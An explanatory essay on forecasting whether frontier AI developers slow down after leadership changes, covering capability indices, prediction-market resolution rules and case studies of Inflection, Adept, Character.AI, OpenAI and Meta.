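# Forecasting whether an AI developer's progress will slow after its leaders change

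## Why people expect progress to slow when leaders leave

When a frontier AI developer loses its leaders, commentators often predict that its progress will suffer. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Forecasting means turning such a prediction into a probability and later checking it against events. This concern came up in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. It came up again on 5 August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up his post as head of Google DeepMind but stayed with Google (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*).

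Commentators usually mean different things by decline. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wondered whether OpenAI would survive. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, told Hetzner that splitting up OpenAI's staff "reduces the pace of innovation". The investor Tunguz doubted that OpenAI would remain the industry's technology leader. Each of these predictions needs its own term. A halt means the developer releases no model better than its previous best within the stated period. A slowdown means its best models keep improving, but more slowly than its own earlier trend. Loss of rank means it falls further behind the best rival model, whatever its own rate of improvement.

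All of these depend on what counts as better. A capability gain is a new model that does better across a range of tasks than the developer's previous best. A higher version number does not guarantee a capability gain. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that critics panned Llama 4 after Meta released it in April 2025, and that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Adding a model to more products is not a capability gain either. Meta's plan to put its next model, Muse Spark, into WhatsApp and its smart glasses gave more people access to the same model. Meta also claims that Muse Spark matches an earlier Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power. That is an efficiency gain, which may help Meta achieve a capability gain later.

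A leadership change happens when the people who direct a developer's research or control its resources leave, are removed or are sidelined. These people are the chief executive, the chief scientist, the head of research, or a group of senior researchers who leave together. Sidelining counts because a person can keep a title but lose all say over what the laboratory trains. The resignation of a single researcher, however famous, does not count, nor does the exit of a finance chief. A licence-and-hire deal does count. This is a deal in which a larger company licenses a developer's technology and hires its leaders and much of its staff without buying the developer.

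### Reasons to expect a slowdown

People expect progress to slow when leaders leave largely because a few people hold much of the important knowledge. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was its first major model to spend extra computation reasoning through a problem before answering. Noam Brown, who worked on it, told Sequoia Capital that it built on years of research, much of which did not work out. Someone who remembers which attempts failed, and why, can save colleagues months of repeating them, and little of that knowledge gets written down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with leading the pretraining of GPT-4 (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text), and credits them and only two others with the first ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning models. Altman is not a neutral source when he praises his staff in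 public, but it is at least plausible that so few people were central to the work.

Departing leaders also take people with them. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic. Three years later, Hetzner's sources cited Anthropic as the worst case for a new split. Such an exit can lower a developer's rank because the developer loses staff and gains a competitor. Existing rivals can also hire its staff away. During the 2023 dispute, the chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company.

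The effect on recruits is harder to see, because nobody announces a job offer that a candidate turned down. A laboratory that loses a well-known scientist may also lose applicants who wanted to work with that person. Kahn reports that Meta, hiring for its new AI unit, offered some researchers at rival companies packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including equity. Such large offers suggest that companies believe few people can do the work.

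A senior leader also has to decide who gets computing power, because a large training run occupies chips that other teams want for their own experiments. When that leader leaves, every team can reopen its claim. But a quarrel over chips may itself have driven the leader out, in which case the departure is a symptom of a problem that was already slowing the work. Teams can also compete for staff. In March 2026 Meta set up an applied AI unit outside the command of its new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and Fortune (2026) reports that the unit pulled in engineers for data collection that some of them found mind-numbing.

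New leaders may also change the direction of research, which takes time even when the change is right. Meta hired Wang in June 2025 to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The company then spent nine months rebuilding its methods, moved away from releasing its models for anyone to download, and shipped Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after its previous flagship, Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents the model as the first product of that overhaul. By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark was close to the leading models but behind them, scoring 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 4 failed before the new leaders arrived, though, and that failure probably explains some of the year-long gap.

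### Reasons to expect little change

The credits for OpenAI's o1 support the view that progress depends on many people rather than a few. OpenAI lists 21 "foundational contributors" to the research, 47 "core contributors" and a larger number of others, with separate teams for safety and testing. A group of that size can lose several members and still contain people who know each part of the system. The credits are weak evidence about any one person, though, because they don't show who would have been hard to replace.

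An AI developer mostly keeps its money and computing hardware when its leaders leave. A parent company such as Google or Meta can go on paying for chips and salaries under their successors. A developer that depends on an outside backer is less protected, because the backer may support the departing staff instead. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave.

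Methods also spread between developers through publication, hiring and imitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed the ten best models of late 2025, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so close together that the laboratories were probably a few months apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Another Epoch AI comparison finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. If outsiders can reproduce most of a leader's advantage within a year, a developer that loses some of its own experts should be able to recover much of what they knew. This is a better reason to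 doubt a slowdown than to doubt a loss of rank, because methods that spread also help rivals. Short gaps do not prove that methods spread, however, because laboratories with similar chips and talent might reach similar results independently.

The successor was often already running the work. When OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, Pachocki replaced him. Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4 as director of research, according to OpenAI (2024). Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was also an insider, having been its chief technology officer, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Such a handover changes who holds the top job more than it changes the daily management of research, so the successor's identity may matter as much to a forecast as the departing leader's.

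### The delay between a decision and a released model

A model reaches the public long after the decisions that shaped it. Researchers first test ideas on small models, where most of them fail. The developer then plans a large training run using the ideas that work, assembles the data and reserves chips. After pretraining, it trains the model further to make it a usable assistant, tests its safety and releases it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but wasn't released to the public until March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the model was evaluated and improved in between.

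Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It puts the longest sensible run at roughly nine months, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better tools. If a run takes four months and testing takes seven, as it did for GPT-4, eleven months pass between the start of training and release, not counting the research that came first. The GPT-4 figure is one case from 2022, and a developer that only retrains the last stages of an existing model can move much faster.

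The first releases after an exit are therefore mostly the work of the people who left. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024 and released o1 four months later, listing him among the foundational contributors. Because he helped build o1, its release doesn't prove that OpenAI could manage without him. Observers can also wrongly blame new leaders for a poor model released soon after a change, when their predecessors planned the training run.

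However, a new leader can cancel a project, postpone a launch or move chips between teams in the first week. Release dates may therefore shift well before the quality of the models does. An early delay may mean trouble, or only that the new leader insisted on another month of testing.

### Two measures of a better model

To detect a slowdown, a forecaster needs a scale that covers models of different years, and single tests do not provide one. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models approach full marks. Its answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model combined from many benchmarks. The method comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues, which models each result as

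$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%; one unit higher, with $\alpha_b=1$, it should score about 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together, 1,324 of them in the paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that share none. Epoch AI then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The points have no meaning alone, but a gain of ten should represent the same improvement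 anywhere on the scale. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers are among the authors, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

On a scale of this kind, a halt in progress, a slowdown and falling behind a rival are numerically distinct. For example, a hypothetical developer's best model might score 150, with a trend of 12 points a year, while a rival's best model scores 155. The developer's progress has halted if nothing it releases over the next year beats 150, and has slowed if its best model reaches only 156. If its best model reaches 162, its progress has not slowed, even if the rival reaches 172 and the developer falls further behind.

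The other measure is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR times experienced professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives a model each task six times and fits a curve of its chance of success against task length to find the 50% point. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's speed, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The current suite has 228 tasks, but METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its January 2026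 figure for GPT-5, before a later correction to its calculations, was 214 minutes, with a range from 117 to 480. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable and does not test every model, so there may be no figure to check a forecast against when its date arrives.

### The forecaster's terms

The remaining terms concern probability, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose a forecaster has found 20 past leadership changes at AI developers, 5 of which led to a slowdown within 18 months.

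The base rate is the share of past comparable cases in which the predicted event happened, here 5 in 20, or 25%. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster judged comparable, and choosing a different set can change the rate considerably. If 8 of the 20 cases involved several senior researchers leaving together, and 3 of those 8 led to a slowdown, the narrower class gives a base rate of about 38%. The narrower class may resemble the new case more closely, but with only 8 cases, one different outcome would shift the rate by more than 12 points.

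A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the prediction is true than if it is false. If a long delay to the next model occurs in 60% of slowdowns and in 30% of other cases, the delay's likelihood ratio is 2. The forecaster converts the base rate of 25% to odds of 1 to 3, then multiplies by 2 to get odds of 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. Even dramatic news would not change the forecast if its likelihood ratio were 1.

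The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the slowdown comes and 0.16 if it does not. Answering 25% for all 20 cases would have averaged about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, so a commentator with inside knowledge should score below 0.19 before anyone pays for that knowledge.

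An unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing has changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, can distort a count of past leadership changes. A developer that usually gains 6 points per release may gain 1 by bad luck, replace its chief scientist, and gain 6 the next time, and the new chief scientist will get the credit. Companies tend to change leaders when things are going badly. Meta's overhaul followed Llama 4, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) places that change after model delays and a series of departures. Past cases chosen because a leader left may therefore include many developers that would have recovered anyway, and others whose slowdown began before anyone resigned.

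## Writing the question so that it can be settled

No result could prove the claim "This lab is finished without its founder" wrong. If the developer's next model does well, the speaker can reply that it would have done better under the founder, or that the end is still coming. A forecaster who wants an answer has to replace each vague word with something a stranger could look up.

The claim that a developer is "finished" without its founder could mean that its progress will halt, that its progress will slow, or that it will lose its rank, so each meaning needs its own question. The ECI is a better measure for all three than METR's time horizon, because METR does not test every model. The claim has no deadline, so each question also needs a start date and an end date. The founder's departure can serve as the start date, but "without its founder" also implies that the departure is the cause.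 It is easiest to leave out the cause at first and ask only what happens after the leader goes.

In the questions below, a developer's best score on a given day is the highest ECI score among the models it has released by that day. The developer's earlier trend is the average yearly gain in its best score over the 24 months before the start date.

1. *Halt:* Will the developer reach the end date without releasing a model that scores at least 1 point above its best score on the start date?
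2. *Slowdown:* Will its best score rise by at least 1 point between the two dates, but by less than three-quarters of what the earlier trend predicts?
3. *Loss of rank:* Will it trail the best rival model on the end date, by a gap at least 3 points wider than on the start date? (A lead on the start date counts as a negative gap.)

If $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the developer's best scores on the start and end dates, $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the best rival scores, and $G$ is the gain that the trend predicts, the answers are Yes when:

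$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{halt:}\quad & D_1-D_0<1\\
\text{slowdown:}\quad & 1\le D_1-D_0<0.75\,G\\
\text{loss of rank:}\quad & (R_1-D_1)-(R_0-D_0)\ge 3\ \text{ and }\ R_1>D_1
\end{aligned}
$$

Each question covers the 12 months from the day the developer announces the leadership change, and Epoch AI's published scores settle all three. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, the questions are void, meaning that the forecaster cancels them and scores nobody. If the developer closes or a larger company absorbs its staff, the questions are not void, and the halt question settles as Yes. Those are the cases the pessimist had in mind, and cancelling the questions then would remove the worst outcomes from the record.

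The thresholds are judgement calls. For a developer that gains 12 points a year, 1 point is a month's progress, so requiring a gain of that size stops a trivial update from ending a halt. With a slowdown threshold of three-quarters, a slightly weak year doesn't count as a slowdown. The forecaster should fix these numbers before any results arrive, because afterwards someone can usually find a threshold that supports either side.

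### One year, three different answers

Suppose a developer's best model scores 140 on the start date, up from 116 two years earlier. Its trend is 12 points a year, so a gain of less than 9 points over the next year would count as a slowdown. The best rival model scores 143. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes for that year.

| What happens | Developer | Best rival | Halt | Slowdown | Loss of rank |
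|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival speeds up | 140 → 152 | 143 → 163 | No | No | Yes |
| Both slow down | 140 → 146 | 143 → 148 | No | Yes | No |
| Developer releases nothing, rival barely moves | 140 → 140 | 143 → 145 | Yes | No | No |

In the first version, the developer keeps exactly to its old pace and still falls from 3 points behind to 11 points behind. Someone who said the lab was finished could cite the gap, someone who disagreed could cite the 12-point gain, and both would have their facts right.

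A forecaster who compares a developer only with its own past may blame the leadership change for an industry-wide problem such as a chip shortage, and one who compares it only with rivals may blame the change for a rival's good year. Combining the two comparisons means asking whether the developer's pace fell by more than its rivals' pace did. In the second version, the developer's yearly gain falls from 12 points to 6. If the best rival's gain fell from 11 points to 5, both have lost 6, and nothing suggests a problem specific to the developer. This question comes closest to what people mean when they blame a departure, but it depends on four estimated rates, each with its own error, so it works better as a check on the other three questions than as a replacement.

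### Six, twelve or twenty-four months

A question about the six months after a leadership change mostly tests whether the new leaders can release what their predecessors prepared, because models are planned long before they reach the public. Such a question is useful for forecasting whether releases will stop, but it is a poor test of whether progress will slow. A developer may release only one model in six months, or none, so the measured rate depends on whether a launch falls before or after the deadline.

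After 24 months the newest models are largely the successors' work, but the answer comes late, and a second leadership change may have made it harder to interpret by then. Twelve months is a compromise that captures some work from both the old and new leaders. The forecaster can also write the question for all three periods and give a probability for each, provided nobody later drops the periods with inconvenient results.

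Any single end date favours whoever released a model last. One trader on Manifold's play-money market *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* thought Google and OpenAI were so evenly matched that the winner would be whichever released a model closest to 31 December. If the question is about loss of rank, a forecaster can reduce this luck by averaging the gap between developers over the last three month-ends. Luck matters more when the question asks whether something happens at any time before the end date, because one lucky week is enough. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract, for example, pays out if a company's model holds sole first place on any day before a set date.

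### How markets decide which model is best

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the event's probability. Both run markets on which company has the best AI model at the end of a month or a year. Polymarket's June 2026 market, *Which company has best AI model end of June*, had about $5 million in trading. These markets settle using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

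Polymarket settles *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* by checking the leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 31 December, with "style control" off. Style control adjusts for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes. Polymarket also runs versions of the monthly market with the adjustment on, such as *Which company has top AI model end of June*, because the two settings can put different models first. Both settings gave the same winner in November 2025, when Accrue's copies of the two Polymarket markets, *Which company has best AI model end of November?* and *Which company has top AI model end of November?*, both listed Google.

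Ties caused the platforms more trouble, because the leaderboard gives models the same rank when votes cannot separate them. In March 2024, two versions of GPT-4 shared first place with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. According to Manifold, which copied the text, Kalshi then clarified, while its market was still open, that rank counted rather than score and that a tie between companies meant No for both. Kalshi kept a similar rule for 2025, according to Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*. Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* lists a new order for 2026: higher score, then more votes, then earlier release. Polymarket settled its November 2025 market by score and will settle its December 2026 market by rank, then score, then the alphabetical order of company names, which puts Google ahead of xAI. Prices from different platforms or years are therefore for slightly different questions, even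 under the same headline.

The markets' rules for ties and check times are worth copying, but their measure is wrong for a forecast of decline. Arena votes record which answers people prefer in conversation, and the markets cover only who ranks first, so a developer could fall from fourth place to ninth without affecting any price. Polymarket's *Next xAI Model* is closer to the halt question because it concerns whether the next model from one named company will reach a set score. A forecaster could turn it into the halt question, measured on a different scale, by setting that score just above the company's previous best and counting any release before the end date.

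### Which models and scores count

Polymarket's rules for the xAI market count a model as released when the public can use it, including through an open beta or an open waiting list, but not through a closed beta. Polymarket's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 8* used the same test. Traders still dispute the boundary. In November 2025 Polymarket opened its own American platform to a small group of testers, and Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how traders argued over whether that made the platform "live".

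The public-access test is too strict for a question about research progress. A developer may give a strong model only to selected customers because it worries about misuse, and under the test its progress would appear to have stopped. But if unreleased models count, the forecaster has to trust the developer's own figures, and Meta's inflated scores for Llama 4 are reason enough not to. A workable compromise is to count a restricted model if some customers outside the company can use it and Epoch AI has scored it.

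One release may also contain several models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that GPT-5 was a "unified system" of models, and that the version with high levels of reasoning topped the Arena leaderboard. Under Polymarket's xAI rules, the highest-scoring variant counts. The same rule works for the ECI, as long as it applies to both old and new models.

A model may be released before the question's end date but scored after it. In 2026 Polymarket ran a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June, and the market settled as No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. To avoid this problem, the question should count models by release date and allow extra time for their scores. Polymarket allows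 seven days for an Arena score. An index built from many benchmarks probably needs longer, and 60 days seems reasonable.

Revisions are harder to handle, because new benchmark results can shift old models' ECI scores. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract ignores any revision made after it expires. That is enough for a contract settled by checking the leaderboard once, but questions about slowdown or loss of rank compare two dates, and scores may be revised between them. Suppose the start-date model scored 140 in the table saved that day, and a year later Epoch AI publishes 142 for it and 148 for the newest model. The developer gained 8 points if the saved score is the baseline, but 6 if both scores come from the new table. With a threshold of 7 points, the answer depends on which table is used. It is better to take every score, including those used to calculate the trend, from the table published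 at settlement, so that they all come from the same fit, and to ignore later revisions.

Markets also have different rules for what happens if the source disappears. Polymarket's year-end market would move to an unnamed "another resolution source", while the market listed in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would settle as No. Under the second rule, a question about whether a developer will beat its previous best would record a halt because a website had closed. It is better to name the substitute in advance. The index published by Artificial Analysis, which also combines several benchmarks, could settle the halt question, which depends only on whether a new model beats an old one. The other two questions depend on distances in ECI points, which another scale does not preserve, so they should then be void.

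Someone still has to apply the rules. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that when a question is vague, traders bet on the opinions of the person who settles it. Adding detail doesn't fully solve this. One reader's reply cites Kalshi's market on whether student debt would be forgiven, whose detailed rules required a law or an executive order. The government forgave debt by another route, and traders who had relied on the headline lost money. Disputed Polymarket questions go to a vote among holders of a digital token, and The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that at least one voter had money on the result in about one in five disputes. The person who settles a forecast about an AI developer should have no forecast of their own on it.

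### When it is unclear that a leader has left

OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Under the rules of Solflare's 2026 market *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*, even an interim chief executive counts as a change, so a similar episode would settle it as Yes. Manifold's *Sam Altman takes temporary leave of absence from OpenAI before June 2025* required an officially announced absence of at least two weeks. A few days without a leader is too short to matter for a forecast about research, so a sensible rule is to void the question if the leader returns within 30 days. If researchers leave during the dispute and don't return, their departure can still count as a separate leadership change.

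A leader may also become chairman or keep another senior role. Kalshi's question would then resolve as Yes, because the chief executive has changed, but the move would not count as a leave of absence under Manifold's rules. For research, the important question is who now directs the work and allocates the chips. Outsiders rarely see this, so the most practical evidence is an announcement that names a successor. Hassabis's move counts by that test, even though he stayed with Google. The test will sometimes be wrong, as when a former leader becomes chairman but still approves every training run.

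When leaders leave over several months, the question has no obvious start date. The forecaster can list, say, six people who direct the research and start the question once three of them have left within six months. The trend used for comparison should still end before the first exit, because any damage from the early departures would lower it and make the later slowdown look smaller than it was.

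### Questions that ask why

None of the three questions can show that the founder's exit caused anything, which is usually what people most want to know. The markets on Altman's dismissal show how hard it is to settle a question of cause. Within a weekend, traders had put up more than $250,000 on Polymarket, some of it on guesses about his removal, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). On Manifold, the creator of the main market let users add their own answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), people added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", which split the probability until the graph was meaningless. The creator promised to pay out on every true answer, which rewarded vague ones. Even after the market calmed down, nearly all the leading answers were versions of the same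 explanation, that the board believed Altman had manipulated its members to remove one of them, Helen Toner.

Astral Codex Ten preferred another market, whose creator offered mutually exclusive answers and could split the payout between them, such as 90% to one cause and 10% to another. But if a fixed list omits the true explanation, everything ends up under "Other". "Halt", "slowdown" and "neither" can share one list because exactly one of them will be true. Loss of rank can accompany any of the three, so it needs a separate question.

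A claim about the founder's effect also depends on what would have happened if the founder had stayed, which nobody observes, but before anyone leaves, a forecaster can ask about both possibilities. Manifold, in an announcement that Astral Codex Ten reproduced, advised creators to write such conditional questions as four outcomes. For a slowdown, a forecaster might give 6% to "founder leaves, slowdown", 14% to "founder leaves, no slowdown", 16% to "founder stays, slowdown" and 64% to "founder stays, no slowdown". The chance of a slowdown is then 6 in 20, or 30%, if the founder leaves, and 16 in 80, or 20%, if the founder stays. The departure does not necessarily cause the ten-point difference, since a failed model can both drive a leader out and slow later work.

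## Counting past leadership changes at AI developers

Leaders have often left AI developers since 2020, but most of the famous cases can't be used to estimate a base rate for halts. In some the leader came back, in others the date the change began is unclear, and in the most recent ones the twelve months that a forecast would cover have not ended. Six usable cases remain, and in three of them the developer halted. All three were small companies whose leaders and researchers went to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so a forecaster can't simply apply the resulting 50% rate to a developer with a rich parent company.

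### Which cases count

A case enters the count if it meets four conditions:

1. Before the change, the developer had released at least one general-purpose language model that it trained itself. Without an earlier model there is nothing for a later one to beat.
2. The people who directed its research or controlled its resources left, lost their posts or lost their say, and did not return within 30 days.
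3. The change has a known date, at least twelve months in the past.
4. Someone has recorded what the developer did in those twelve months.

The first condition is looser than the definition of a frontier developer. It includes Adept and Character.AI, which probably never had models close to the best of their day, but leaving them out from the start would leave four cases from three developers.

Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 fails the second condition. Within three days, more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). His interim replacement lasted less than 72 hours, and he was back within days, so the episode doesn't show how OpenAI would have fared without him.

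The group that left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic is harder to leave out of the count, because it is the exit that people cite most, but its outcome is difficult to classify. OpenAI's main new language model of 2021 was Codex, which wrote computer code, and whether it was better than GPT-3 depends on the task. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until more than two years after the exits. Careful readers could disagree about whether progress halted, and few benchmarks from that time are still in use to settle the question.

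Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but the merger did not push out any leader relevant to this count. Hassabis led the combined laboratory, and Jeff Dean, Google Brain's best-known leader, was still a technical lead of Google's Gemini models in August 2024, according to *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (Cai, 2024). Stability AI lost its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, in March 2024, the same month as the exits at Inflection. *Do shake-ups at 2 high-profile AI companies signal more to come?* (Kopytoff, 2024) treats the two together, but Stability AI is known for image generators, which the ECI does not score. xAI's co-founders left at intervals from 2024 onwards, and outsiders don't know which of them were directing the research, so there is no single date from which to measure a slowdown.

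The table lists the remaining cases. "Backer still paying" means the developer still had a parent company or investors willing to fund large training runs after the change.

| Announced | Developer, and who left | Results already weak? | Backer still paying? | Released in the next 12 months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2024 | Inflection: chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder Karén Simonyan and most staff, to Microsoft | Model no, business yes | No | Inflection 3.0, without a clear independent score | Halt (disputed), loss of rank |
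| 14 May 2024 | OpenAI: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling advanced AI | No | Yes | o1, o3 | Neither |
| 28 June 2024 | Adept: chief executive David Luan, four other co-founders and about two-thirds of staff, to Amazon | Unclear | No | No better model on record | Halt, loss of rank |
| 2 August 2024 | Character.AI: both founders and about 30 researchers, to Google | Unclear | No | No better model on record | Halt, loss of rank |
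| 25 September 2024 | OpenAI: technology chief Mira Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and research vice-president Barret Zoph | No | Yes | o3, GPT-5 | Neither |
| June 2025 | Meta: the managers of its Llama models lose control to Alexandr Wang; Yann LeCun leaves later in the year | Yes | Yes | Muse Spark | Neither |

The column on backers is the most vulnerable to hindsight bias, because anyone who fills it in already knows which companies stopped. A company that stops also loses rank almost automatically. Leading models' scores on the ECI rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so a company that made no progress for a year in that period fell much more than 3 points further behind.

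### Three companies that gave up the race

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, is the clearest case of a halt. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google in August 2024. In the announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), the company said it would make greater use of other companies' language models "alongside our own" and put more effort into post-training, the later stage that adapts a model to a product. By 2 October it had abandoned its own large models. A forecaster relying on the August announcement would have expected a slowdown at worst.

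Character.AI's new interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, blamed the cost of training frontier models, which he said had become "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*). Character.AI had raised $150 million the year before. On the day Perella's decision became public, OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round, 44 times as much. Futurism later reported that Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue and was still relying on open-source models.

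That makes it hard to blame the founders' exit for the halt. They may have left because they could see that the company would not be able to pay for its next models, in which case the halt would have happened even if they had stayed. Or investors may have been willing to fund the company under Shazeer, one of the best-known researchers in the field, but not under Perella. Google valued Shazeer enough to make him a technical lead on Gemini within three weeks of the deal.

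Adept trained models to operate ordinary business software. It had raised over $410 million by the time Amazon hired Luan and several colleagues, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that Amazon took about two-thirds of the staff, and Reuters put the number who stayed at about 20, so Adept had probably employed around 60 people. The remaining staff kept selling software agents that ran on its existing models.

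Adept gave a reason similar to Character.AI's. In a statement reproduced in AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024), the company said that pursuing its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models" (large general models on which companies build products). Adept had also held talks with other technology companies, including Meta, which decided against a deal. Since Adept was seeking a rescue before Luan left, his departure looks more like the end of its money problems than the start of its research problems. Companies do have an interest in giving this explanation, since few would admit that the people who understood the models had gone.

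Inflection is the case on which two honest scorers could disagree. Less than two weeks before its founders left, it released Inflection-2.5, which nearly matched GPT-4 in the company's own tests, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). But Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had no effective business model for its chatbot, Pi, which had more than a million active users. Microsoft then hired him, Simonyan and most of the other employees, and licensed the technology for a reported $650 million. In *The new Inflection* (2024), Inflection AI presented the change as a move towards customising models for business customers, under a new chief executive, Sean White.

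Inflection AI kept releasing models. On 7 October 2024 it launched a package for businesses, which SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI partners with Intel on new LLM appliance* (2024) describes as an appliance plus a cloud service. Inflection AI's *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* identifies the model as Inflection 3.0. A year after the exits, White told Tech Brew in *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Inflection was still producing models with more parameters than before and competitive scores, but would not join the race to build systems with hundreds of thousands of chips. He mentioned that his technology chief had "just" published a post about a new family of models. The interview appeared nine days after the twelve-month deadline, so the new family could have been released before or after it.

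Inflection still counts as a halt here, because the halt question resolves as Yes when a larger company absorbs most of a developer's staff. This rule stops a prediction of decline from surviving on a technicality because a remnant of the company remains, and Inflection is a hard test of it. Inflection clearly lost rank, since White himself said the company had left the race.

White also claimed that Inflection had kept its know-how for training models. He compared this know-how to "alchemical texts" passed between researchers, and listed Apple, Netflix and Amazon among the companies that lacked it. If he was right, a laboratory can lose most of its researchers and keep its know-how, at least for models of a size it has already built. But he was selling that know-how to customers at the time, and Inflection did not attempt a frontier model that would have tested his claim.

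### OpenAI and Meta kept releasing

OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Sutskever, in May 2024 and much of the rest of its research leadership four months later, and neither loss led to a halt. Sutskever announced his departure the day after OpenAI showed GPT-4o, and Leike resigned within hours. The two had jointly run a team to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its existing computing power (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*), but Leike later wrote that the team had at times struggled to get the chips it needed. His exit therefore probably did little harm to OpenAI's capabilities, and may even have freed some computing power for other teams. It did matter for safety research, which a forecasting question about halts does not measure.

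The start of the twelve months for Sutskever is uncertain. He joined the other directors in removing Altman in November 2023, and Hetzner reports that he had barely appeared in public since. If he had already lost his say over research by then, the period should run from November 2023 to November 2024. GPT-4o and o1 both appeared in that time, so the answer is still No.

The second exit came on 25 September 2024, when Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced that they were leaving. Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI the following week, so they evidently did not think its progress was about to stop. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The latter came more than ten months after the departures, enough time for the successors to have made some of the decisions behind it, so this case is better evidence than the release of o1 four months after Sutskever left.

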